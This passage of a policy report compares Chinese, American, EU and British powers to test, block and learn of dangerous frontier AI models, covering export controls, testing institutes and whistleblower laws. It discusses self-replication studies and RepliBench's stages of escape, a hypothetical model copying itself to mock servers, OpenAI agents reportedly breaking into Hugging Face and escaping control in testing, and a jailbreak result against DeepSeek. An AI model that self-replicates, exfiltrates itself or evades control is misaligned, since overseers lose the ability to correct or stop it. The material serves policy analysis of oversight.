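Regulators have 30 working days to process a complete filing for a recommendation algorithm. The generative AI rules set no deadline, and companies have commonly waited several months. The CAC had accepted 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, and has accepted more since. It does not publish the applications it turns down, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it rejects a service or find out why.

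Regulators can warn or fine a company that breaks the rules, and DLA Piper notes that they can also suspend its service or business licence, block it or blacklist it. For a large developer, losing the Chinese market would usually hurt more than the fine. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against services that had failed to file, had weak security reviews or did not label AI-generated content. In June the agency opened a platform for public complaints.

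### Models used in-house or released as weights

The generative AI rules exclude research and development that the public cannot access. A Chinese company can therefore train a frontier model and let its staff use it without filing anything with the CAC. OpenAI's models were in internal testing when they broke into Hugging Face, so a Chinese developer in the same position would not have had to file yet.

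The rules are less clear for downloadable weights. They apply to a provider that uses generative AI to offer a service, and a developer that only publishes weights is arguably not offering one. Anyone who uses those weights to build a public chatbot in China would have to complete the filing process for it. Many open-weight developers also run their own chatbots in China, which gives the CAC some influence over them. But the security assessment covers a service with its filters in place, and people who download the weights can run the model without those filters.

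### What Beijing has added since late 2025

An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI innovation, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Legal 500 points out that the article creates no detailed duties for companies, although it gives regulators a statutory basis for writing some.

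China sets much shorter deadlines than California for reporting incidents. Under CAC rules in force since November 2025, most network operators must report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must do so within one. California allows 15 days for most AI incidents. However, the Chinese rules define seriousness mainly by damage, so an alarming test result that harmed nobody would not qualify. Incidents that do qualify include a leak of more than a million people's personal data or direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

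Ethics review comes closest to covering work inside a company. The industry ministry and other departments issued trial measures on 3 April 2026 that require organisations to set up ethics committees. Most projects need only the approval of the organisation's own committee. Some riskier projects, including models with a strong influence on public opinion and highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings, may also need a review by outside experts. According to DLA Piper, reviewers consider fairness, human well-being, and whether a system is controllable and trustworthy.

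An earlier draft, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, explicitly covered scientific research and technology development. If the final measures are equally broad, they apply long before a model is released. But review by a committee of the developer's own staff is still self-certification. The term "controllable" is also as vague as "unduly" in the Beijing statement.

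The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national policy for 2026 to 2030, covers AI safety at greater length than the previous plan did. aisafetychina's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a special issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, highlights plans to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments. The plan also calls for risk management throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Its only examples of risks are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches". None of these resembles a Beijing red line, though the newsletter reasonably defends general language in a plan that has to last five years.

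A general AI law is on the agenda, but nobody has published an official draft. The State Council, China's cabinet, promised in May 2026 to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). In March, the legislature had promised only to strengthen its research on the subject. Concordia AI predicted in its newsletter that the legislature would keep adding AI provisions to existing laws, and so far it has largely done that. In August it considered adding a chapter on autonomous vehicles to the road safety law, as Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. The laws it adopted on 6 November, listed in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), did not include one on AI.

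### Curbs on exporting the strongest models

Beijing has moved faster on exports. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), relied on three unnamed people, two of whom said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones.

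The same report described a discussion in May among Chinese legal experts, summarised in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. The experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, a security review for more advanced technology, and, for the most sensitive frontier models, either a ban on public release or release only within China. These limits on release were only a proposal, but they would be much closer to a red line than anything in the filing system.

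On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The announcement is MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), MOFCOM being the commerce ministry. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through its annex item by item. A developer would need a licence to export the technology of a large model that met any one of these conditions:

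- its training took at least 10^26 computing operations, the size at which California's law begins to apply;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

According to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), at least two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, exceed two trillion parameters. The draft would also restrict AI agents that can divide a task into at least 20 steps, work in groups of at least 60 and use at least 200 tools.

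The ministries would ban some exports altogether. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, give the example of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. The ministry told them that it wanted to keep such technology from non-state actors and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The ban overlaps with the Beijing red line on cyberattacks but would apply only to exports, so a company could still build the technology and use it in China. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, explains that the ministries are managing exports of the technology and not the technology itself.

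The exemptions are wide. A company could let foreigners use a restricted model through an API, app or website without an export licence. Models that are already open would fall outside the controls, and new open releases would get automatic licences, as Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) explains. These exemptions make sense if Beijing wants Chinese open models to spread around the world, but much less sense as a way to enforce red lines, because nobody can recall published weights.

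The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November, and the licensing rules will apply only once they publish a final list. But since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any technology in the draft. CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) quotes the Ministry of Commerce as saying registration will help it understand demand for exports and guard against risks.

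Registration is not a licence. The main details MOFCOM asks for are the technology's exporter, recipient, destination, purpose and value, not safety test results. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered by 22 October, six days after the announcement, and had completed open releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the same account's assurance that AI companies could continue their commercial work "as usual".

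### Two scholars' drafts of an AI law

Chinese scholars have drafted two AI laws that would regulate development as well as public services. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, led the project that produced one, published in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (DigiChina, 2023). A group of legal scholars and an engineer at the state-affiliated institute CAICT wrote the other, published in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Neither draft has legal force. Legal 500 treats them as evidence of what Chinese academics think, and they do not show what the government will propose.

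The Academy's draft contains a proper licensing system. A new National AI Office would keep a "negative list" of products and services that nobody could develop or provide without a permit. The office would choose entries based on their economic and social importance and the harm they could cause if someone attacked, altered, destroyed or stole them. These criteria do not clearly cover a model that acts dangerously by itself, although the office could probably list it anyway.

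An applicant would need qualified safety staff, technical means of controlling the system, an emergency plan and a security assessment report. It would have to be a Chinese legal entity with a Chinese citizen in charge. The office would check the application within 10 working days, then decide within 45 days, which it could extend by 10 more. It could suspend a permit after a major safety incident, and later revoke it. A developer would need a new permit whenever technical improvements changed the risk.

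Zhang and colleagues would require a licence only where another law already requires one. They would place heavier duties on "critical AI", which includes foundation models (general-purpose models that others can build on) above a certain size. Developers of critical AI would have to register, assess risks at least once a year and accept random government inspections. Developers of general-purpose AI would also have to report their safety assessments to the authorities.

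| | Academy's model law, version 1.0 | Draft by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | Permit for everything on the negative list | Only where another law requires it |
| AI research | Covered | Excluded |
| Free, open-source AI | Covered | Excluded |
| Largest company fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of annual revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover |

The second draft's exclusions for scientific research and open-source AI matter more than its slightly larger fine. A developer might argue that a frontier model is scientific research while it is being tested, and open-source AI once its weights are released for free. If the authorities accepted both arguments, the model could go from training to worldwide release without the law ever applying to it.

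### The self-replicating model in China

Suppose a Chinese company, instead of an American one, has the hypothetical self-replicating model, with the same test result on 7 December 2026 and the same release planned for 15 January 2027. The model exceeds every threshold in the draft export list.

| What happens to the model | Main Chinese rule | What the test result changes |
|---|---|---|
| The company uses it only in-house | Ethics review | The committee may object, but has no set limit to apply |
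| The company launches a chatbot in China | Filing and security assessment | Probably nothing, unless officials ask about replication |
| The company publishes the weights | Export registration | Nothing; the company has to register anyway |
| The company sells access abroad through an API | None specific to AI | Nothing |
| A copy reaches an outside server | Incident reporting | Nothing, but the company must report within four hours if the damage is serious enough |

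No rule clearly requires the company to tell the government about the mock test. If it did tell the CAC, officials could ask for changes or refuse the filing, which would keep the chatbot off the Chinese market. They would have little need to cite a rule about replication. Their power over the other uses is less certain. A company could avoid the question by keeping the model in-house or selling it only to foreigners.

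Under the Academy's draft, the company would already have needed a permit to develop the model if it was on the negative list. If the model's new ability to replicate counted as a change in risk, the company would have to apply again. An application made on 7 December could pass its first check by 21 December, and the office would then have until 4 February to decide, or 14 February with the extension. The planned January release would have to wait unless the office decided early.

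### Does Beijing already have a licensing power?

Chinese regulators arguably already have most of the powers they need to enforce red lines. The CAC can keep a public AI service off the market, which is the hardest power for a Western regulator to obtain. Its mandate includes national security, which could easily cover a model able to replicate itself or help make a biological weapon. Regulators could add tests for those abilities to the security assessment by revising a standard, without new legislation.

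The export rules support this reading. Officials wrote numerical thresholds for frontier models within months and made registration compulsory on the day they announced it. MOFCOM can also extend registration to other kinds of export by issuing a notice. Yuyuan Tantian adds that testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so government departments can do it themselves. That is a fair point about computing power, but officials also need expertise and access to models before release.

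On the other reading, the system serves the wrong purpose, and changing that would take more than a few extra tests. The duty to file depends on a service's influence over public opinion, which has little to do with whether it is dangerous. A model that designs pathogens for a few laboratories may have no such influence. The 2026 enforcement campaign was mostly about filing, data, labels and harmful content. The CAC also shares responsibility with the ministries of industry, commerce and public security, among others. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, called in March for a cross-department emergency mechanism with regular drills, which suggests that one did not yet exist or did not work well enough.

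Beijing also has economic reasons not to use such a power. The government wants companies throughout the economy to adopt AI, and Premier Li Qiang praised China's open models in his 2026 work report. Stopping a leading model over a risk that had not yet hurt anyone would conflict with the push for adoption and the support for open models. Western governments also have economic reasons to hold back, but in China the officials who would have to stop a national champion answer to the leadership that is promoting it.

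The second reading describes the present system better. Regulators have the authority to decide about a public service in China and can impose a serious consequence, but they lack a written limit on dangerous abilities and a reliable way to detect those abilities. The first reading still matters as a forecast, because Beijing could add both quite quickly if an accident or an order from the top leadership changed its priorities.

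The easiest improvement would be to add a self-replication test to the security assessment, but the test would cover only public services in China. A model could escape from its developer's data centre months before the developer filed it with regulators. To prevent that, Beijing would need a rule that applied during development. Of the measures and drafts discussed here, only the Academy's permit would clearly let an authority refuse permission at that stage.

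## Who tests models and writes the standards, and can they stop a release?

Before any authority can add a self-replication test to its rules, someone has to design the test, get access to the model before release and decide what result counts as a failure. In the West, government testing bodies get early access to many frontier models, but only the EU's AI Office could order a developer to withdraw one. In China, the internet regulator can keep a chatbot off the market but mainly tests its content, while the institutes that test for dangerous abilities have no power over developers.

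### Washington

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It cannot compel developers to hand over models, so it relies on agreements with them. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements, joining earlier partners that included Anthropic and OpenAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which are the right versions to test for a red line on ability.

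The centre has since weakened. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). In April its new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it has stopped publishing its research. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a reported instruction from the administration to stop.

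In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics quoted by ABC News worry that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others expect the move to bring more prominence and perhaps more money, and both could be right. But the centre never had the power to block a model, and unpublished results can't create public pressure on a developer to delay a release.

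President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives the main decision on hacking abilities to a different agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). Officials build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director then determines which models are "covered frontier models", subject to the voluntary 30-day review. Only cyber capabilities count towards this status, so a model would not qualify because it could help design a pathogen.

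Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the White House did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how officials would report the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could go undetected if developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short.

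The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and judges which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already do classified work, so they could provide a second opinion while keeping the test questions secret. Secrecy is reasonable because a developer could train a model to do well on questions it had seen.

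CAISI also has no power over export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. The company disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all its customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). It could restore them only with the department's permission, which it was about to receive by 1 July (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). CAISI's testers can warn the officials who impose such controls, but those officials decide whether to act.

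### London and Brussels

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year according to the American comparison, the largest published figure for a state tester. It tests models for cyberattack abilities, help with biological and chemical weapons, and abilities that could lead to a loss of human control. In October 2026 it published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026). Like CAISI, it depends on developers' consent. It can advise a company to delay a model or ministers to press for a delay, but it cannot order one.

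The AI Office has the opposite combination: the European Commission can have a model withdrawn, but the office does not appear to have published a test of any frontier model. For its own tests, the Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to a model through an API or even to its source code. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a model that may pose a systemic risk. But the office's strongest powers are designed for models already on the European market. It receives a report on a model by launch day, when British testers may already have had the model itself for weeks.

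### Beijing and Shanghai

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) does not test models itself. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China abroad. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. Because it is a coalition, the government did not have to choose one institute over the others, but no single body has clear responsibility for testing Chinese frontier models.

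Several of its members do test models, including CAICT, a state academy under the industry ministry, and two state-backed research organisations, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI. Between them, they check for content that China considers harmful to its national image and for catastrophic risks, such as a model advising someone on how to make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear. Another member, an industry ministry centre called CCID, has little background in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide support services or to speak for industrial development.

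None of these institutes appears to have a legal right to see a model before its release. They can easily download an open-weight model, but only after it is released.

| Body | Legal standing | Access before release | Red-line risks tested | Own power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Part of the Commerce Department | By agreement | Cyber, biological and chemical | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of the science department | By agreement | Cyber, biological, chemical, loss of control | None |
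| EU AI Office | AI Act | A report by launch; fuller access on demand | Four risks in the code of practice | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, through the Commission |
| CnAISDA (China) | Network with government support | None known | None itself | None |
| CAICT (China) | Institute under the industry ministry | No known right | Some catastrophic misuse, alongside content | None |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (China) | State-backed laboratory | No known right | Cyber, biological, chemical, replication, deception | None |

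### Two tests of self-replication

Chinese and British researchers have both tested whether models can copy themselves, with apparently contradictory results.

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They connected two open-weight models to software that let them run commands on a computer, and told the models to copy themselves. A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B in 90%. Neither was among the strongest models of its time.

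The UK AI Security Institute published *RepliBench* four months later. Its researchers divided an escape into four stages: obtaining money and computing power, getting the weights out of the developer's systems, installing a copy elsewhere, and keeping it running for a long time. They wrote 20 groups of tasks covering these stages and tested five frontier models on them. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups and on the hardest versions of nine. It could rent a server, but models struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that none of the five yet posed a credible threat of replicating on its own.

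The Fudan test measured whether a model could start a second copy of itself when its weights were already on the machine, while the British test measured whether a model could manage each part of an escape. The Fudan models had arguably crossed the line under the Beijing statement's wording, which covers exact copies, but they were far from making a copy that nobody could shut down. An authority using the Fudan test would have had to ban ordinary open models in 2024, while one using the British test would have allowed the strongest model on the market.

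Both results are old for this field. In December 2025 the British institute reported that models' success rate on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. But the disagreement about what to measure remains, and it affects the pass mark more than any improvement in the models does.

In its July 2025 tests, Shanghai AI Laboratory placed most models in the green zone for replication and some reasoning models in the yellow zone. It could not rule out that most of the models were already in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons, and said it needed more detailed threat modelling to assess this further.

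CAISI's best-known published evaluation, which compared models from China's DeepSeek with American ones in September 2025, concerns misuse more broadly. When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak. But the test did not measure how much the answers would help a criminal, so it does not establish whether the model had crossed the red line on weapons.

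### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

China's main AI security standards come from TC260, a cybersecurity committee. Most are officially recommendations, but China Briefing, a business consultancy's publication, explains that regulators use them to judge whether companies comply with binding laws. State-owned companies may also require them in tenders before any law does. A company that wants a filing number or a government customer therefore has little choice but to follow them.

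The clearest case is TC260's basic security requirements for generative AI, issued in 2024 and made a national standard in November 2025. Companies use them for the security assessment that supports a filing. They must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, test the model on a random sample of at least 1,000, and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Companies had registered more than 700 generative AI models by the end of 2025, according to China Briefing, so they have applied a numerical pass mark on a large scale.

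International red lines lack numerical pass marks like these, but these numbers suit a different problem. A 90% pass mark allows up to 100 bad answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for insults, but hardly for working instructions for making a nerve agent. The 2024 version asked providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. Outside firms reportedly charge only 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to help with a filing. A serious test of whether a model can help people make such weapons, with novices working in a laboratory, would cost far more.

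TC260 has been paying more attention to frontier risks. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, added loss of control to the committee's list of AI risks. The framework is guidance and does not set a test result at which a developer must stop. It matters mainly because the committee can later write standards for the risks on its list.

In July 2026 TC260 published a draft standard for classifying AI applications by setting, task, capability and autonomy. Companies would then give each application one of five grades, based on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. If more than one grade applied, the strictest would count. According to China Briefing, regulators could later attach heavier filing duties or licensing to the top levels. That would give regulators a way to use a voluntary standard to stop a release. The draft is hard to use for red lines because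 it grades applications, not models. Two products built on the same model could get different grades, and a model still in its developer's laboratory might not get one at all.

European standards become binding in a similar way. Once the Commission lists a standard from CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 in the EU's official journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the part of the AI Act it covers. A company may ignore the standard, but must then prove compliance another way. Most of JTC 21's work so far concerns uses such as hiring and medical devices. For frontier models, the code of practice serves the same purpose until a suitable standard exists.

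California's SB 53 is a weaker version. It requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards. If a company promised to follow a CAISI testing guideline, the state's attorney general could penalise it for breaking that promise, even though the guideline is voluntary.

Chinese and Western experts already write AI standards together in a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI risks. A company can be certified under it regardless of what its models can do. A shared standard for a red line would have to specify a test and what result counts as failing, which is harder to agree on than a management process.

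### Should the testers be able to say no?

Developers give CAISI and the British institute early access to models, often with safeguards removed, partly because these bodies pose little threat to a launch. If they could block a release after finding a dangerous ability, developers who now cooperate freely might share as little as possible and dispute every result. For much the same reason, aviation accident investigators are often separate from the regulators who ground aircraft.

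This argument is good as far as it goes, but it defends separating the tester from the decision-maker and does not justify having no decision-maker. Nor does it apply where developers have no choice about access. Three bills now before Congress or in draft would give the United States both compulsory testing and a power to block, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department:

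- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally or released. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, with independent organisations doing the testing.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

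The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the Beijing red lines need, because it also covers models that companies use only in-house. It would keep the evaluators' findings separate from the secretary's decision, and would let CAISI require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. This delay is a weakness because models have sometimes gone from failing a test to passing it in less time.

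In the meantime, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire private, external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. These auditors could make up for some of CAISI's lack of staff, though the companies would be paying them.

### Could one side's results count for the other?

If China and the United States accepted each other's tests, developers would not have to repeat them, and each government would know more about the other's models. The closest existing arrangement is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of friendly governments founded in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members include the United States, Britain, the European Commission, Japan and Kenya. Under its *Mission Statement* (2024), members plan to develop common testing practices and may run joint tests and share results "as appropriate". China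 does not appear to have joined.

Even these members have not promised to accept one another's results. In a joint statement on risk assessment, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed that outside evaluators should be able to repeat and check assessments, but each member remained free to use its own methods and decide how much risk to accept. Their first joint exercise, on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, covered general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in different languages, none of which is a red-line risk. The American and British institutes went further on their own in late 2024, when they jointly tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but their governments already had a long history of sharing secrets.

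The US and Chinese governments have so far discussed something more modest. On 10 November 2026, a week before presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In such an exchange, each side would explain how it tests models, but neither would have to reveal its results or act on the other's.

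A shared testing standard could still be useful. British and Fudan researchers have reached opposite conclusions about replication, and American and Chinese officials could easily do the same and then accuse each other of hiding something. The two sides could agree on what counts as a copy, how many attempts a model gets and what tools it may use without revealing any secrets. Agreeing on hacking tests will be harder because the NSA's benchmarks are classified.

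Trust in the testers is a bigger obstacle. A government has reasons to report that its own companies' models are safe and its rival's are not. When CAISI published the DeepSeek comparison, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented it as an evaluation of American versus "adversary" AI. Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept such a result without checking it, however good the testing was. CnAISDA could discuss the methods with CAISI, but it has no test results of its own to share.

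CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to test its open-weight models, and a laboratory in Shanghai could download the same weights, repeat the test and publish any results that differ. The two governments could begin by comparing results on models that both can run. This would not work for Claude or GPT, because Chinese testers would need access that Washington is unlikely to allow, or would have to rely on an American testing centre that no longer publishes its findings.

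## Can employees report a crossed red line safely?

Employees see a model much earlier than outside testers, foreign or domestic, who must wait until its developer gives them access or releases it. When the hypothetical self-replicating model copied itself to mock servers, only its developer's staff knew, and no Western or Chinese law clearly required the company to tell a regulator urgently. If the managers kept quiet, an authority would probably learn of the result only from an employee.

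The employee would need a channel that the company cannot watch and a recipient with the power to investigate. The law would have to recognise the complaint, which is difficult when the danger is not yet illegal. The employee would also need protection from dismissal, lawsuits and criminal charges for revealing secrets.

Employees cannot report incidents they have not noticed. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. But OpenAI has also admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents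 it knew about, which an employee with access to the records could supply.

### California's protection for safety staff

California's SB 53 protects some employees more than others, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Any employee may report a breach of the law, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. Employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" may also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. It is unclear who belongs to this group. A court might include most of a company's security staff or only a few members of its safety team.

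The danger must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without human oversight, or a model that evades control. These categories overlap a good deal with the Beijing red lines. But the employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the harm could reach the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A tester who has watched a model copy itself to a mock server would struggle to estimate how many people might die as a result. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage reporting.

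Companies may not use contracts or internal rules to block these reports, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Safety staff can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send the reporting employee monthly updates and brief the board every quarter. LawAI points out that a company could probably still identify who reported, because few people may be eligible to use the channel.

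The law does not cover contractors, although developers often hire them to attack models and evaluate their safety. An earlier draft covered them, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Outside evaluators have no protection either, and the law does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

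The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against an employee. A lawsuit is a bigger threat, because the employee can claim damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation, and the law shifts some of the burden of proof to the company.

The attorney general's power to act on a report is less certain. LawAI sees no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. But the case against OpenAI relies on California's general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which may give the office broader power to intervene. If the courts accept this use of those laws, the attorney general could act on an employee's warning about a danger that SB 53 does not forbid.

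### Brussels and London

The European Commission opened a reporting tool for breaches of the AI Act in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of companies that provide general-purpose models can use it, anonymously if they wish. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and reports on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Officials can question an anonymous source through a secure inbox.

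For the first eight months, confidentiality was the main safeguard. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people from retaliation if they report breaches of the AI Act. The directive lets them go public if the danger is imminent or the authorities fail to act, which is an important advantage over SB 53.

The AI Office is also a better recipient than any in California, because the Commission can test a model and take it off the market. But the report has to concern a breach, and the AI Act does not ban a model for being able to copy itself, so the employee would have to argue that the company had failed to assess or reduce the risk. An engineer in San Francisco could send such a report to Brussels, but if fired for it, the engineer probably could not use the directive to get the job back, because it works through the laws of EU member states.

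British law protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even when nobody has broken a law. This protection suits AI risks well, but Britain has no frontier-model regulator that could act on such a report.

### The bill in Congress

The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector whistleblowers, and existing laws mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call it the strongest proposal so far because it would cover dangers that are not yet illegal, including many frontier AI risks.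 Federal law already applies the "substantial and specific" standard to government employees, and the courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe before reporting a danger.

The table applies these rules to the self-replicating model.

| Who reports what | California | EU | Grassley's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety tester reports the danger, but the company has broken no law | Protected, if the danger is catastrophic | Not protected | Protected |
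| An engineer on another team reports the same danger | Probably not protected | Not protected | Protected |
| A contractor reports a breach of the AI law | Not protected | Protected | Protected in the defence-bill version |

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to a Senate committee the day Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it and appears to have stayed there. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Neither version appears to have become law by early December.

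Even some supporters of AI regulation rank whistleblower protection below other measures. In a September 2026 letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked the Senate for binding standards and independent audits as a minimum. It listed whistleblower protection among the other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

There are no public figures yet on how often employees use the new channels. California's attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of employees' reports every year from January 2027, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Commission does not appear to have released figures for its tool.

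### What speaking up has cost OpenAI's staff

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. His refusal put at risk vested shares that Sayidali and colleagues value at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and later published an internal policy on raising concerns. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws covered only illegal acts.

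In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluator METR in the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (机器之心, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused the three of giving confidential information to outside safety evaluators without following its procedures. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that they say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety.

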